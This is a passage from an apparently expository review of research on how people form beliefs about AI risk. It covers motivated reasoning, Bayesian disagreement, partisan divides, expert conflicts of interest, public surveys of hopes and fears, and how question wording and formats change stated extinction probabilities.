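The replications suggest that people may judge politically awkward numbers by a harsher standard, but leave little reason to think that clever people do so more. The claim that intelligent people are especially good at fooling themselves is therefore not a good reason to dismiss an AI researcher's view, though these results don't suggest that mathematical skill makes her immune to bias either.

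### Wishful thinking in forecasts

Desirability bias is the tendency to judge an outcome more likely because one wants it to happen. It is the form of motivated reasoning most directly relevant to forecasts, but the evidence for it is more mixed than people often assume.

*The Influence of Outcome Desirability on Optimism* (Krizan and Windschitl, 2007) reviews experiments on whether wanting an outcome makes people expect it. The clearest results came from card games in which people predicted whether the next card would carry a mark. They predicted a marked card more often when it would win them money than when it would lose them money. But when experimenters asked for a probability rather than a prediction, wishes had much less consistent effects. This makes sense if hope mostly affects predictions when the evidence favours neither answer. When half the cards carry a mark, for example, a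 player has no better reason to say "yes" than "no", so she may as well give the answer she hopes is true. A p(doom) is a probability, so the card games may be weak evidence about how wishes affect it.

*The Heart Trumps the Head* (Tappin, van der Leer and McKay, 2017) reports a clearer effect on real forecasts. Before the 2016 American presidential election, the researchers asked 900 people whom they wanted to win and whom they expected to win. Participants then read polling evidence that favoured either Clinton or Trump, and answered again. Because many Trump supporters expected Clinton to win, the researchers could separate news that people wanted from news that confirmed what they already thought. People revised their forecasts more after welcome news, and whether the news confirmed their expectations made little difference.

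Almost nobody wants humanity to die out. If desirability bias affects forecasts of extinction, it should lower nearly everyone's estimate, including those of people who are already worried. It can't easily explain why one expert says 0.1% and another 30%, since both want the same outcome. A critic who attributes that difference to motivated judgement needs to identify a motive the two experts don't share, such as a wish to have been right or to keep a job.

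### Different beliefs without a motive

Suppose two people both think there is a 10% chance that AI will cause a catastrophe, and both read the same warning from a scientist at an AI company. By Bayes' rule,

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

where the likelihood ratio is how much more probable the warning would be if the danger were real than if it were not. A probability of 10% corresponds to odds of 1 to 9.

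The first reader thinks that scientists rarely raise false alarms. She puts the chance of such a warning at 80% if the danger is real and 20% if it is not, a ratio of 4. Her new odds that the danger is real are 4 to 9, a probability of about 31%. The second reader thinks that companies issue warnings mostly for publicity. He puts the chance at 55% if the danger is real and 50% if it is not, a ratio of 1.1. His new odds are 1.1 to 9, a probability of about 11%.

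They now disagree by 20 percentage points, although they started with the same estimate, read the same text and followed the same rule. Neither wanted a particular answer. An observer who knew only that the second reader owned shares in AI companies might conclude that greed had biased his judgement.

Druckman and McGrath (2019) raised this problem for research on climate change in *The Evidence for Motivated Reasoning in Climate Change Preference Formation*. Many studies had found that Republicans and Democrats respond differently to the same climate science. They pointed out that people who want to be accurate but trust different sources would do the same. In *Thinking Clearly About Causal Inferences of Politically Motivated Reasoning*, Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020) explained why an ordinary experiment doesn't solve the problem. Researchers can randomly assign the evidence people see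 but not their politics. People with different politics also have different prior beliefs, so their reactions could come from those beliefs rather than from political loyalty.

Little (2025) proves in *How to Distinguish Motivated Reasoning from Bayesian Updating* that for any person whose motives distort her beliefs, there could be another with no such motives but different starting beliefs who would reach exactly the same conclusions. More data on their conclusions alone would not help us tell them apart. For example, the second reader's distrust of companies might come from a wish to feel safe, in which case the ratio of 1.1 would reflect that motive without revealing it.

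Some experiments separate the effect of people's preferences from the effect of their prior beliefs. Babcock and colleagues randomly assigned people to be plaintiffs or defendants, so the two groups had the same beliefs on average before they learned their roles. Dawson, Gilovich and Regan (2002) took a similar approach in *Motivated Reasoning and Performance on the Wason Selection Task*. They asked people to test a rule linking a personality trait to early death by choosing which of four cards to turn over. Most people doing this kind of task neglect the card that could prove the rule wrong, but those who believed they had the trait were far more likely to choose it. In *Of Preferences and Priors*, Celniker and Ditto (2024) measured both people's prior beliefs and their preferences, and found that each independently affected how they rated a scientific study.

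Motivated reasoning is therefore real, but a difference of opinion is not enough to diagnose it. The nanotechnology experiment does not show that its participants were engaged in it. Kahan and colleagues chose at random who read the paragraphs, but egalitarians may have had long-held reasons, good or bad, to distrust what industry does with new materials.

### Party loyalty and beliefs about AI

The evidence on AI itself comes mainly from surveys, which show who believes what. In *The Potential for Political Backlash Against AI* (*Public Opinion Quarterly*, 2026), Borwein, Magistro and colleagues asked 6,056 Americans and Canadians how they thought AI would affect workers, firms and consumers. They grouped people by the pattern of their answers, using a statistical method called latent class analysis. A significant share of the public thought AI would harm consumers and replace workers' skills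 rather than complement them. These beliefs predicted support for policies that delay job losses over policies that help workers adapt, and they divided voters along existing party lines.

*Mapping the Mindsets* (Magistro, 2026) identifies four types of people from a survey conducted in November 2023. "Complementers" expect AI to enhance what workers can do, "substituters" expect it to replace them, "skeptics" doubt that it will have the promised effects, and "uncertains" don't know. Substituters were more likely to favour taxes on automation, limits on immigration and heavy regulation of AI.

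The survey can't establish that group loyalty causes the party divide. People in different parties tend to have different jobs and read different news, which could also explain it. Beliefs about AI may also shape party loyalty. For example, a worker may expect AI to replace her because her employer has started using it, and may then prefer whichever party promises to protect her.

*The Politics of AI* (Bloom and Makridis, 2026) shows that a party gap can have an ordinary explanation. In early 2026, 30.1% of Democrats and 25% of Republicans used AI frequently at work. Once Bloom and Makridis allowed for education, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance, and it reversed when they also compared people in the same occupations and industries. A gap in how likely people were to see AI as a threat to their jobs was harder to explain this way. The two parties had been about equally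 likely to see a threat through 2025, but by early 2026 they differed by 4.2 percentage points.

Republicans and Democrats have moved further apart in their attitudes to AI companies. Axios (2026) reports that OpenAI's reputation score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher two years later. In the same poll, 40% of Democrats and 32% of Republicans expected AI to harm their careers and wages. Deep and lasting values are unlikely to explain a reputation gap that grew this fast. Donald Trump returned to the White House during those two years and embraced AI, which may have reassured his supporters and put off his opponents.

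Even here, people may not be distorting the evidence to suit their side. Whether voters treat the president's enthusiasm as a good or bad sign will depend on whether they trust his judgement, as with the two readers of the scientist's warning. Axios also notes that younger voters lean left and worry more about entry-level jobs. The divide doesn't extend to every company, since the party gap was only 1 point for Anthropic, which had quarrelled with the Trump administration over military and surveillance uses of its models.

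Democrats and Republicans still agree on a good deal. In a 2026 survey by the Annenberg centre, 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans said the government had done too little about AI, according to ScienceBlog's *Most Americans think AI will make their lives worse*. Northeastern University reports that Magistro and her colleagues found support for retraining workers across party lines. In Britain, the social research institute NatCen says earlier research found only a small link between political attitudes and preferences about specific uses of AI.

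Material interest may explain some differences that political party doesn't. *Causal Beliefs about the Economic Effects of AI* compares 1,100 local politicians in Canada with 5,510 of their constituents. The politicians were more likely to expect AI to complement workers and less likely to expect it to replace them. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for differences in the make-up of the two groups. Politicians may be more hopeful because AI doesn't threaten their own jobs, but they may also hear more from businesses that use it, or be more optimistic in general.

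Following the same people as their circumstances changed would help separate these explanations. If workers of all parties became more worried soon after AI entered their occupation, party loyalty would be a poor explanation. The Russell Sage Foundation's *Tracking Americans' Causal Beliefs about A.I. in the Workplace* describes a project in which Magistro will run four surveys over 18 months and compare people by party and job exposure to AI. All of this research concerns jobs, prices and regulation. Someone who expects AI to take her job may give no thought to whether it could wipe out humanity, so a party divide over job losses doesn't show that there is one over extinction.

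### Small biases in long arguments

Most laboratory effects of motivated reasoning are modest. Someone might rate a study as 10% or 20% more convincing if they like its conclusion than if they don't. But a person's view of AI risk depends on a long chain of judgements. What she wants to be true could bias how she frames the question, which arguments she reads, how much she believes each one, which she remembers later and which experts she trusts.

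An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose two people would both put the risk at 10% if they were unbiased, but each makes five judgements, and each judgement shifts the odds by a factor of 1.2 in the direction that person prefers. Together, the five judgements shift the odds by a factor of 1.2⁵, or about 2.5, so someone inclined towards alarm ends up at about 22% and someone inclined towards calm at about 4%. Neither would notice the bias, because it was small at every step.

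The framing of the question may matter most. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), lists six things that must all happen for a catastrophe to occur, and multiplies their probabilities to get about 5%. Nate Soares, who researches AI safety, argues in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (2022) that many things must all go right to avoid catastrophe, which makes disaster seem the default. Both framings are legitimate, and nothing suggests that either writer chose his to get the answer he wanted. But someone who wanted a low or a high number could largely produce it by choosing one framing and never trying the other.

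The calculation assumes that all five biases push the same way and that nothing corrects them. If two of the five pushed the opposite way, the odds would change by a factor of only 1.2, and the person inclined towards alarm would end up at about 12%. A good counterargument can also undo several steps at once. Because biases can compound, bias among experts might be larger than any single experiment suggests, but we don't know the total, or its direction in any given person.

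Trusting other experts can add to the problem. Suppose one researcher raises her estimate of the risk because a respected colleague is worried. If a third researcher then raises his because both of them are worried, he has counted the colleague's opinion twice. Communities of optimists can become overconfident in the same way. Researchers can avoid some of this double counting by stating two estimates, one based on their own reading of the evidence and one that includes other people's views.

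### Conflicts of interest among experts

AI developers may hold shares in their companies, and few people like to think their work could do terrible harm. Safety researchers depend on funders who consider the danger serious, and they might lose friends as well as income if they decided it was not. But a link between job and belief is weak evidence of bias, because people who are already worried about AI are more likely to go into safety research.

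We can use the two readers' calculation to judge both groups by the same standard. Suppose an employee with shares in an AI company would call its systems safe 95% of the time if they were safe, and 76% of the time if they were dangerous. Her reassurance has a likelihood ratio of 95 ÷ 76, or 1.25, in favour of safety, so it should lower a listener's estimated probability of danger from 10% to only about 8%. Suppose a campaigner would issue a warning 95% of the time if the systems were dangerous, and 76% of the time if they were safe. His warning should raise the estimate from 10% to only about 12%.

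Statements against the speaker's own interest deserve more weight. On the same figures, the employee would warn 24% of the time if the systems were dangerous and 5% of the time if they were safe, a ratio of 4.8. Her warning should raise a listener's estimate of the chance of danger from 10% to about 35%. If the campaigner said the systems were safe, the estimate should fall from 10% to about 2%. A listener who ignored everyone with a conflict of interest would miss this evidence.

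It is often unclear whether a statement goes against the speaker's interest. In *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, the Institute for Family Studies points to the investment interests of David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, and of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. An investor would usually profit from light regulation, which is a reason to give his reassurances less weight, but not to call them false. The institute has publicly warned about AI, so it also has a position to defend.

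Warnings from AI companies are harder to interpret. A company that calls its product dangerous might lose customers, or it might impress investors with how powerful the product is. In October 2023 Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of spreading fear to win rules that would keep AI in the hands of a few companies. If he was right, their warnings served their interests and deserve little weight. The same standard applies to his reassurances, because Meta gave its models away and stood to lose from such rules.

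## Surveys of the public's hopes and fears

Companies, campaigners and politicians do much of the public arguing about AI. Morris (2026), in *VET*, considers this discourse polarised and identifies four common narratives in it: hype, doom, denial and normalcy. Most people take no part in the argument and may not think in the same way. Surveys show little of the bunching at both ends of the scale that we would expect if the public were split into two opposed camps. People who see more benefit from AI do tend to see less risk, as we would also expect from such a split, but this pattern has more than one explanation.

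### How many people hold extreme views

In June 2023, Guingrich and Graziano surveyed 402 US residents for *P(doom) versus AI optimism*, recruiting them through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They asked how far participants agreed with statements such as "I worry that AI will take over the world", and most disagreed. The average score on these statements was 3.40 on a seven-point scale where 4 is neutral, according to OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis*.

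That average is only a little below neutral, and Hedrih (2026) notes in *Most Americans don't fear an AI apocalypse, according to new research* that participants' answers tended to be divided. The statements also measure worry rather than probability. Two people could both put the chance of an AI takeover at 5%, but only one of them might worry about it.

Guingrich and Graziano randomly assigned some participants to talk to a chatbot (ChatGPT, Replika or Anima) for at least ten minutes before the survey. The conversation made almost no difference to their attitudes, though it left them less interested in talking to another chatbot. Personality mattered more. People who were agreeable, socially confident or familiar with technology tended to view AI's large-scale impact more favourably, while lonely or neurotic people tended to view it less favourably. These links don't show that either group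 is mistaken, though anxiety may lead people to exaggerate the danger and cheerfulness may lead them to overlook it.

A larger American survey, *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (2025), asked 1,236 people how concerned they were about robots becoming sentient, on a scale from 1 to 7. About 12% were not at all concerned and 22% were extremely concerned. The other 66% were spread fairly evenly over the five answers in between, with 11% to 17% choosing each.

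As with star ratings, the same survey answers can give different impressions depending on how they are grouped. In Verasight's *People worry AI could dominate humans*, a survey of 1,509 American adults in the summer of 2025, 25% were not at all concerned about AI dominating humans, 28% were somewhat concerned, 20% very concerned and 21% extremely concerned. Verasight combined the last three groups and reported that 69% of Americans were concerned. It could equally have combined the first two and reported that a majority were no more than somewhat concerned.

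### Hopes and fears in the same person

Guingrich and Graziano also asked about AI's effects on society. OwnYourAI gives average scores of 5.29 out of 7 for agreement that AI can have a positive impact and 5.06 for agreement that it can have a negative one. Many people must have agreed, at least to some extent, that AI can do both, because these averages add up to 10.35. If the public consisted of optimists and pessimists whose hopes and fears were mirror images, so that someone who gave 7 to the benefits gave 1 to the harms, each person's two scores would add up to 8. Some of the excess may come from a general tendency to agree with questionnaire statements.

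Most participants were therefore ambivalent about AI's effects on society, even though Guingrich and Graziano describe the public as generally positive. Participants were more one-sided about its effects on their own lives, tending to agree that AI could affect them positively (4.20) and to disagree that it could affect them negatively (3.15).

More recent polls seem to show much less optimism. *Only 16% of Americans Think AI Will Help Society*, by Landes, cites Pew Research Center figures in which about one in six Americans expects AI to benefit society over the next two decades. In June 2026 the technology news site TechCrunch covered a study under the headline *Only 16 Percent of Americans Think AI Will Have a Positive Impact on Society*. Opinion may have worsened since 2023, but the questions also differ. Someone who thinks AI *can* do good may still doubt that it will do more good than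 harm. People who do not expect AI to benefit society do not necessarily expect disaster.

Civiqs' *Public Perceptions of AI* (2025) shows how much a question's wording can affect the answers. In August 2025, 44% of Americans called AI generally a bad thing and 35% called it a good thing. When Civiqs asked about AI's present impact on the world, 49% said it was negative, 18% said it was positive, and a third said neither. So at least 17% of Americans called AI a good thing without saying that its present impact was positive.

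A poll that asks people to choose between good and bad cannot count those who expect both. Separate questions about hopes and fears can at least give a minimum. In a survey by the AI company Anthropic, 48% of respondents named curing diseases as a hope and 64% named job loss as a fear, according to TokenFeed's *Americans fear AI will take their jobs and then their thoughts*. These shares add up to 112%, so at least 12% of respondents named both, and at most 48% did. Those who hope for a cure may not expect one, and if the respondents were users of Anthropic's chatbot, as TokenFeed's account implies, they may be more hopeful than other people.

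Psychologists disagree about whether to treat hope and fear as opposites. *Attitudes towards AI* introduces a questionnaire that scores people on a single scale from aversion to enthusiasm. Someone with strong hopes and strong fears would score near the middle, as would someone who has never thought about AI. A common alternative scores positive and negative attitudes separately. *Intuitive judgements towards artificial intelligence verdicts of moral transgressions* uses this second questionnaire and keeps the two scores separate because the answers do not form a single dimension.

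Optimism about AI could also be a way of ignoring its dangers. *On pessimism aversion in the context of artificial intelligence* proposes a measure of this, "AI pessimism aversion", and tests it on 543 people from several countries. But scores on the measure overlapped strongly with answers to simple questions about positive and negative attitudes to AI. A high score may therefore show only that someone likes AI. Showing that they had neglected its dangers would require an independent standard of how dangerous AI is.

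### How Germans rated 71 statements about AI

Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024) studied hopes and fears in much more detail in *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*. They asked 1,100 people, chosen to resemble the German population, about 71 statements on what AI might do or be within ten years. Each person rated 15 statements picked at random, so about 230 people rated each one. Participants said whether they expected each statement to come true, how risky that would be for them personally, how useful it would be, and whether it would be positive or negative overall. The table shows eight of the statements, with the answers converted to a scale from −100 to +100, where 0 is neutral.

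| In ten years, AI… | Will happen | Risk | Benefit | Overall value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| is misused by criminals | 68 | 68 | −27 | −66 |
| supervises our private life | 56 | 67 | −28 | −51 |
| can no longer be controlled by humans | 18 | 57 | −24 | −46 |
| destroys humanity | −20 | 42 | −29 | −43 |
| creates valuable works of art | 15 | −11 | −38 | −16 |
| drives cars independently | 69 | 36 | 22 | 4 |
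| carries out medical diagnoses | 47 | 21 | 32 | 16 |
| improves our health | 20 | 5 | 31 | 24 |

Across all 71 statements, ratings averaged 35 for risk, −5 for benefit and −20 for overall value. Only 16 statements had a positive overall value. These averages depend heavily on the choice of statements, which covered warfare and crime as well as medicine.

People rated the destruction of humanity as less risky than the supervision of private life. They thought supervision likely and destruction unlikely, so their risk ratings may have combined how bad an event would be with how likely it was. They also rated valuable AI art as less useful than the destruction of humanity, perhaps because the scale ran from "useless" to "useful" and had no option for "harmful". Brauner and colleagues acknowledge that quick ratings capture first impressions rather than careful assessments.

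Statements that people rated as riskier were usually rated as less useful (the correlation was −0.52, where −1 is a perfect inverse relation and 0 is no relation). Brauner and colleagues then used the risk and benefit ratings together to predict overall value. A benefit rating 10 points higher predicted a value about 7 points higher, and a risk rating 10 points higher predicted a value about 5 points lower. The two ratings accounted for about 96% of the variation in value between statements.

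Benefit therefore had more weight than risk, but people's overall verdict on AI was still negative because they saw a lot of risk and hardly any benefit. Multiplying the average ratings by their weights gives 0.67 × (−5) − 0.49 × 35, or about −20. Benefit's larger weight may be partly due to wording, because "useful" and "positive" are closer in meaning than "high-risk" and "negative".

The ratings show no sign of wishful thinking about which developments will happen. The correlation between how likely people thought a development was and how much they liked it was only 0.05. They thought criminal misuse was almost certain and strongly disliked the idea, and they doubted that AI would create many jobs or increase social justice.

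### Explanations for the inverse correlation

Brauner and colleagues interpret the inverse correlation as a cognitive bias in which people play down the benefits of whatever seems risky. The affect heuristic predicts this, since someone who judges by a general feeling will rate a disliked use of AI as both dangerous and useless. But criminal misuse of AI is more dangerous than its use in medical diagnosis and less useful to most people, so accurate raters would also produce an inverse correlation if the list contained enough examples like these.

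The choice of statements could even create a correlation that doesn't exist among AI's possible effects in general. Researchers have little reason to ask about developments that are neither risky nor useful. If they leave these out, most of the remaining developments are risky, useful or both, so one that is not useful is more likely to be risky. Brauner and colleagues mention this effect, known as Berkson's paradox, as a limitation.

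They also averaged each person's ratings and found a correlation of −0.64 across people, meaning that those who saw more risk in AI tended to see less benefit. This finding is separate from the correlation across topics, as an invented example shows. Anna gives AI surveillance 8 out of 10 for risk and 2 for benefit, and AI diagnosis 4 for risk and 6 for benefit. Ben gives every answer two points more. Both think surveillance is riskier and less useful than diagnosis, so the correlation across topics is negative. But Ben sees more risk and more benefit in AI than Anna does, so the correlation across people is positive.

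The correlation across people is better evidence for the affect heuristic, because real differences between surveillance and diagnosis cannot explain why one person is gloomier than another about AI as a whole. Chance may explain a little of the correlation, since someone who happened to be shown more of the grim statements would report more risk and less benefit. People may also have reasons for their general outlook. Those who trust companies to test their products will expect AI to be both safer and more useful than others do, because of what they believe about companies rather than how they feel about AI.

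In Hanel, Lins de Holanda Coelho and Monteiro's model of their survey data, fear and other feelings predict the consequences people expect from AI, which in turn predict their attitudes to it. The model fitted the data well, but a model in which expected consequences cause the fear might fit the same correlations.

*Cognitive impairment and danger to humanity, or personal assistant and learning tool* reports an exception to the general pattern. Among women in a Serbian sample, those with more positive attitudes to AI were more likely to see ChatGPT as a danger to humanity. The researchers suggest that people who like AI may know more about it, including its risks. The result appeared in only one subgroup, so it could be due to chance.

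### Comparisons with experts and with China

In *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2025), Brauner and colleagues asked 119 academic AI researchers, most of them in Germany, to rate the same 71 statements and compared their ratings with the public's. The weights in the table come from comparing people rather than statements, so the public's weights differ slightly from those given earlier.

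| | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating for "will happen" | 25 | 13 |
| Average risk | 19 | 35 |
| Average benefit | 15 | −5 |
| Average overall value | −4 | −20 |
| Weight of risk in overall value | −0.20 | −0.36 |
| Weight of benefit in overall value | 0.62 | 0.70 |
| Correlation of risk with benefit, across people | −0.30 | −0.64 |

The experts' ratings were more favourable on average, but not for every statement. They rated a society divided by AI at −78 overall, compared with the public's −40, but rated self-driving cars at 50, compared with the public's 4. They also thought it far less likely that AI would destroy humanity (−76, compared with −20) or escape human control (−24, compared with 18). Only about 25 experts rated each statement, so their figures for individual statements are rough.

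Experts' ratings of risk and benefit were less closely linked than the public's, perhaps because people who know a technology well can judge its dangers and uses separately. Their answers also varied more and included more extreme ratings in both directions. Experts may have given risk less weight because they know AI better, but people who worry a lot about its dangers may also be less likely to build a career on it. Brauner and colleagues recruited the experts through their own contacts, published email addresses and referrals, and most of the roughly 450 researchers they approached did not take part.

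One pattern among the experts could indicate wishful thinking. Those who viewed AI more positively also thought its developments were more likely to happen, with a correlation of 0.39, compared with 0.04 among the public. Experts' hopes may be raising their expectations, but they may also like AI because they expect it to work well.

A smaller study by the same team, *Cultural Dimensions of AI Perception* (2024), compared 52 people from Germany with 60 from China. The Chinese participants were more optimistic about AI's benefits to society. The Germans were more cautious in their ratings, but risk counted for less in their overall verdicts. They gave benefit about twice as much weight as risk (0.72 and −0.34), while the Chinese participants gave the two almost equal weight (0.48 and −0.46). The researchers recruited people they could easily reach, so the differences may not hold for the two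 countries as a whole.

### Whether warnings of extinction crowd out other worries

Some critics see a choice between worrying about extinction and worrying about the harm AI does now. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a 2023 *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". These critics assume that attention to one danger takes attention away from the other.

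Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments in 2024, with 10,800 participants. Participants in the first and third were American, and those in the second were half American and half British. One group read five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity. Another read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and a third about AI's benefits. A control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that the headlines would differ in topic but not in style.

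Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing catastrophes, immediate harms and benefits. In the later experiments they also rated how likely each was within ten years and how large its impact would be.

The catastrophe headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not lower ratings of AI's capability to cause immediate harm, which rose slightly, by 0.18 and 0.12 points, though the second increase could be due to chance.

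The best evidence for distraction came from the second experiment, where people who read about catastrophe rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 predictions in advance across the three experiments, and the result narrowly missed significance after they corrected for the likelihood that a few of so many tests would look significant by luck. The third and largest experiment found a difference of 0.11 points in the opposite direction, which was also compatible with chance.

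In every group of the third experiment, people thought immediate harms were more likely than catastrophe but rated the impact of the two as about equal. Taken literally, these ratings mean that human extinction would matter no more than biased decisions or lost jobs. This may be scope neglect, or people may use the top of any ten-point scale for anything very bad.

Other evidence suggests that people who worry about one AI risk tend to worry about others too. Clearer Thinking asked people about 16 concerns, including job losses and plagiarism, and found that every pair was positively correlated. A single factor, people's general level of concern, accounted for about half of the variation in answers. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, draws the same conclusion from Hoes and Gilardi's results.

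The experiments tested what people think just after reading a few headlines, using rating scales on which concern about one danger can rise without concern about another falling. Ordinary readers seem able to worry about extinction and other dangers at once. But parliaments have limited time for debate and charities have limited budgets, so extinction could still displace other subjects there. Critics who fear that outcome would need evidence about laws and funding.

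### Fear of AI in six occupations

People's fear of AI also depends on what the AI is used for, which a general question about "AI" hides. In *Fears About Artificial Intelligence Across 20 Countries and Six Domains of Application*, Dong, Conway and colleagues asked 500 people in each of 20 countries to rate from 0 to 100 how afraid they were of AI working as a doctor, judge, manager, care worker, religious worker or journalist. AI judges were the most or second-most feared in all 20 countries, and AI journalists were the least or second-least feared in 17. Average fear was above 64 in India, Saudi Arabia and the United States, and below 53 in Turkey, Japan and China.

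Dong and colleagues thought that people fear an AI worker when it seems to lack the human qualities the job needs. Participants rated how much each job required eight traits, such as warmth, fairness and intelligence, and how far AI could ever have them. Fear was about one point lower on a 100-point scale for each trait on which participants' ratings suggested that AI could meet the job's requirement.

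The number of matching traits accounted for only 0.4% of the variation in individual people's fear, but 40% of the variation in average fear between occupations and countries. The second figure is higher because averaging over 500 people removes most of the personal quirks that dominate a single answer. It fell to 15% once Dong and colleagues allowed for some occupations being more frightening than others in every country. People also feared AI judges considerably more than the number of matching traits predicts, so something other than missing human traits must worry them about AI in court.

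Participants also guessed how afraid most other people in their country were. Those who were more afraid themselves tended to give higher guesses, with correlations from 0.49 in South Africa to 0.74 in China. The students with the advertising boards similarly used their own choice to predict everyone else's. Participants also tended to guess too high, with the share of guesses above the true national average ranging from 51% in China to 64% in Nigeria. In Britain and South Korea, Dong and colleagues offered half the participants a reward for accurate guesses, but it made no significant difference.

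## Tests of how the question changes the stated probability

Some surveys ask people how likely an AI catastrophe is, rather than how much they worry about it. The answers depend on the elicitation format, such as a percentage, a "1 in X" chance or a set of ranges. In one survey, changing the format lowered the median estimate of extinction risk by a factor of several hundred thousand.

### Percentages and "1 in X" chances

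That survey accompanied the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the 2022 contest in which specialists and superforecasters debated threats to humanity. Karger and colleagues also put the tournament's questions about extinction to 912 college graduates, who answered in percentages. They then showed the same group ten examples of events with known probabilities, including a tossed coin landing tails (1 in 2), a person dying from lightning in their lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming president of the United States (1 in 10 million). Participants then answered the extinction questions again, this time in the form "a 1-in-X chance". The table shows their median answers.

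| | As a percentage | As "1 in X", after the examples |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction by 2100 from any cause | 5% (1 in 20) | 1 in 15 million |
| Human extinction by 2100 caused by AI | 2% (1 in 50) | 1 in 30 million |

The median for AI fell by a factor of 600,000. In expected deaths, that is the difference between 160 million and about 270.

These medians do not show that most people changed their answers so drastically, because a median can fall sharply when the least worried people are given a way to state much smaller chances. Suppose five people put the risk at 0%, 1%, 2%, 20% and 50%, which gives a median of 2%. If the three with the lowest answers meant "practically nil", they might switch to chances of 1 in 30 million or less when the format lets them. The median would then be 1 in 30 million or less, even if the other two people still said 20% and 50%. The average would fall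 only from 14.6% to about 14%.

Ezra Karger, who led the study, thinks people who state a low probability often don't know the difference between 2% and 1 in 300,000. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), he gives the example of Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission. When a journalist asked her for the probability that AI would cause human extinction, she said she was an optimist and put it at about 15%. If other people also use percentages this way, a survey that asks for them will make the public look more frightened than it is.

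The "1 in X" answers may be no closer to what people believe, because the examples can act as anchors. Karger's team later repeated the exercise without the least likely examples, and several people chose the lowest probability still on the list. They seem to have meant that extinction was as unlikely as anything the researchers could name, so their answers don't show whether they thought the chance was one in a thousand or one in a billion. The format also confuses some readers. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) warns that people may take 1 in 700 for a bigger risk than 1 in 500, because 700 is the bigger number.

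Many people may believe only that extinction is very unlikely, and work out a figure when asked, using whatever numbers the question supplies. So neither format probably reveals a number they already had in mind. Karger and colleagues also introduced the examples and the "1 in X" format together, so we can't tell how much of the drop came from each.

Researchers can compare question formats by testing them on rare events with known frequencies, such as deaths from bee stings. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that a project led by his collaborator Pavel Atanasov was doing this, and that some formats had produced more accurate answers among the first few hundred people. A format that works better for bee stings would also be a better choice for questions about AI, although people have heard of someone dying from a sting and have no similar example for AI.

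### Worded scales and "fifty-fifty" answers

Asking people to rate a risk in words can also give a very different impression from asking for a number. In April 2023, Rethink Priorities, an American research organisation, used a worded scale and estimated that 66% of US adults thought extinction from AI "not at all likely". In June it asked 2,407 adults for the percentage chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The most common answer was around 1%, and 13% said there was no chance, but the median was 15% and the mean was 26%.

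If two thirds of people consider extinction not at all likely, and half put its probability at 15% or more, some people must do both. The comparison is rough, because Rethink Priorities asked in its April poll about the next 10 and 50 years, and people may think extinction is more likely over a longer period. Still, Khan's answer shows that a person can describe herself as optimistic and give a probability of 15%.

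Labels on the answers can further distort the stated probability. Randle and Eckersley (2015) surveyed 2,073 people in four English-speaking countries, and 24% put the chance of human extinction within 100 years at 50% or more. The lowest possible answer was 1 in 100, labelled "No chance, almost no chance", and 2 in 10 was labelled "Slight possibility". Anyone who chose an answer by its label could record a 20% chance of extinction while meaning that it was a remote prospect.

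An answer of 50% is especially hard to interpret because people often say "fifty-fifty" to mean "I have no idea". Fischhoff and Bruine de Bruin (1999) argued in *Fifty–Fifty = 50%?* that many people who answer 50% in surveys mean this, rather than that the event is as likely as not. Such answers are more common when people fill in a blank than when they mark a point on a visible scale from 0% to 100%.

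Suppose 80 out of 100 people think the chance of an AI catastrophe is 2%, and the other 20 have no idea and write 50%. The mean is (80 × 2 + 20 × 50) ÷ 100 = 11.6%, almost six times the 2% estimate, but the median is still 2%. In a real survey, people with opinions disagree, so the median would rise too. With 20 "don't know" answers near the top, the median is the 50th lowest of the 80 real estimates, so five eighths of the people with an opinion are at or below it.

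Rethink Priorities attributes its mean of 26% to a long tail of people who gave high numbers. Some of them may have meant "I don't know", while others may expect a disaster. A follow-up question can separate the two groups. The Health and Retirement Study, a long-running survey of older Americans, has asked people who answer 50% whether they think the event is as likely as not or are just unsure. Pollsters could do the same with questions about AI.

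### Wording experiments on AI researchers

People who work with numbers every day also change their answers when the question changes. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, surveyed researchers who had published at leading AI conferences in 2016, 2022 and 2023, and gave randomly chosen groups different versions of the same question. The 2023 survey had 2,778 participants. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of the 2022 and 2023 surveys.

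Every question about when AI would reach a milestone had two versions. In the "fixed-years" version, researchers stated the probability that AI would reach the milestone by given dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years away. In the "fixed-probabilities" version, they stated how many years it would take to reach given probabilities of 10%, 50% and 90%. A consistent person's answers to either version would lie on the same curve of probability over time.

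In a 2023 survey, AI researchers gave different forecasts depending on how the question was asked. Some were asked how likely it was that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people within fixed numbers of years. Their answers implied a 50% chance within 34 years. Others were asked how many years it would take to reach given probabilities, and their answers implied a 50% chance within 17 years. The fixed-years version had also produced later dates in the two earlier surveys. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which covers the first of them, reports the effect in all its forecasting questions and says there is no clear guidance on which version is more accurate. AI Impacts gives the two versions equal weight, which is a reasonable compromise but doesn't ensure that the average is accurate.

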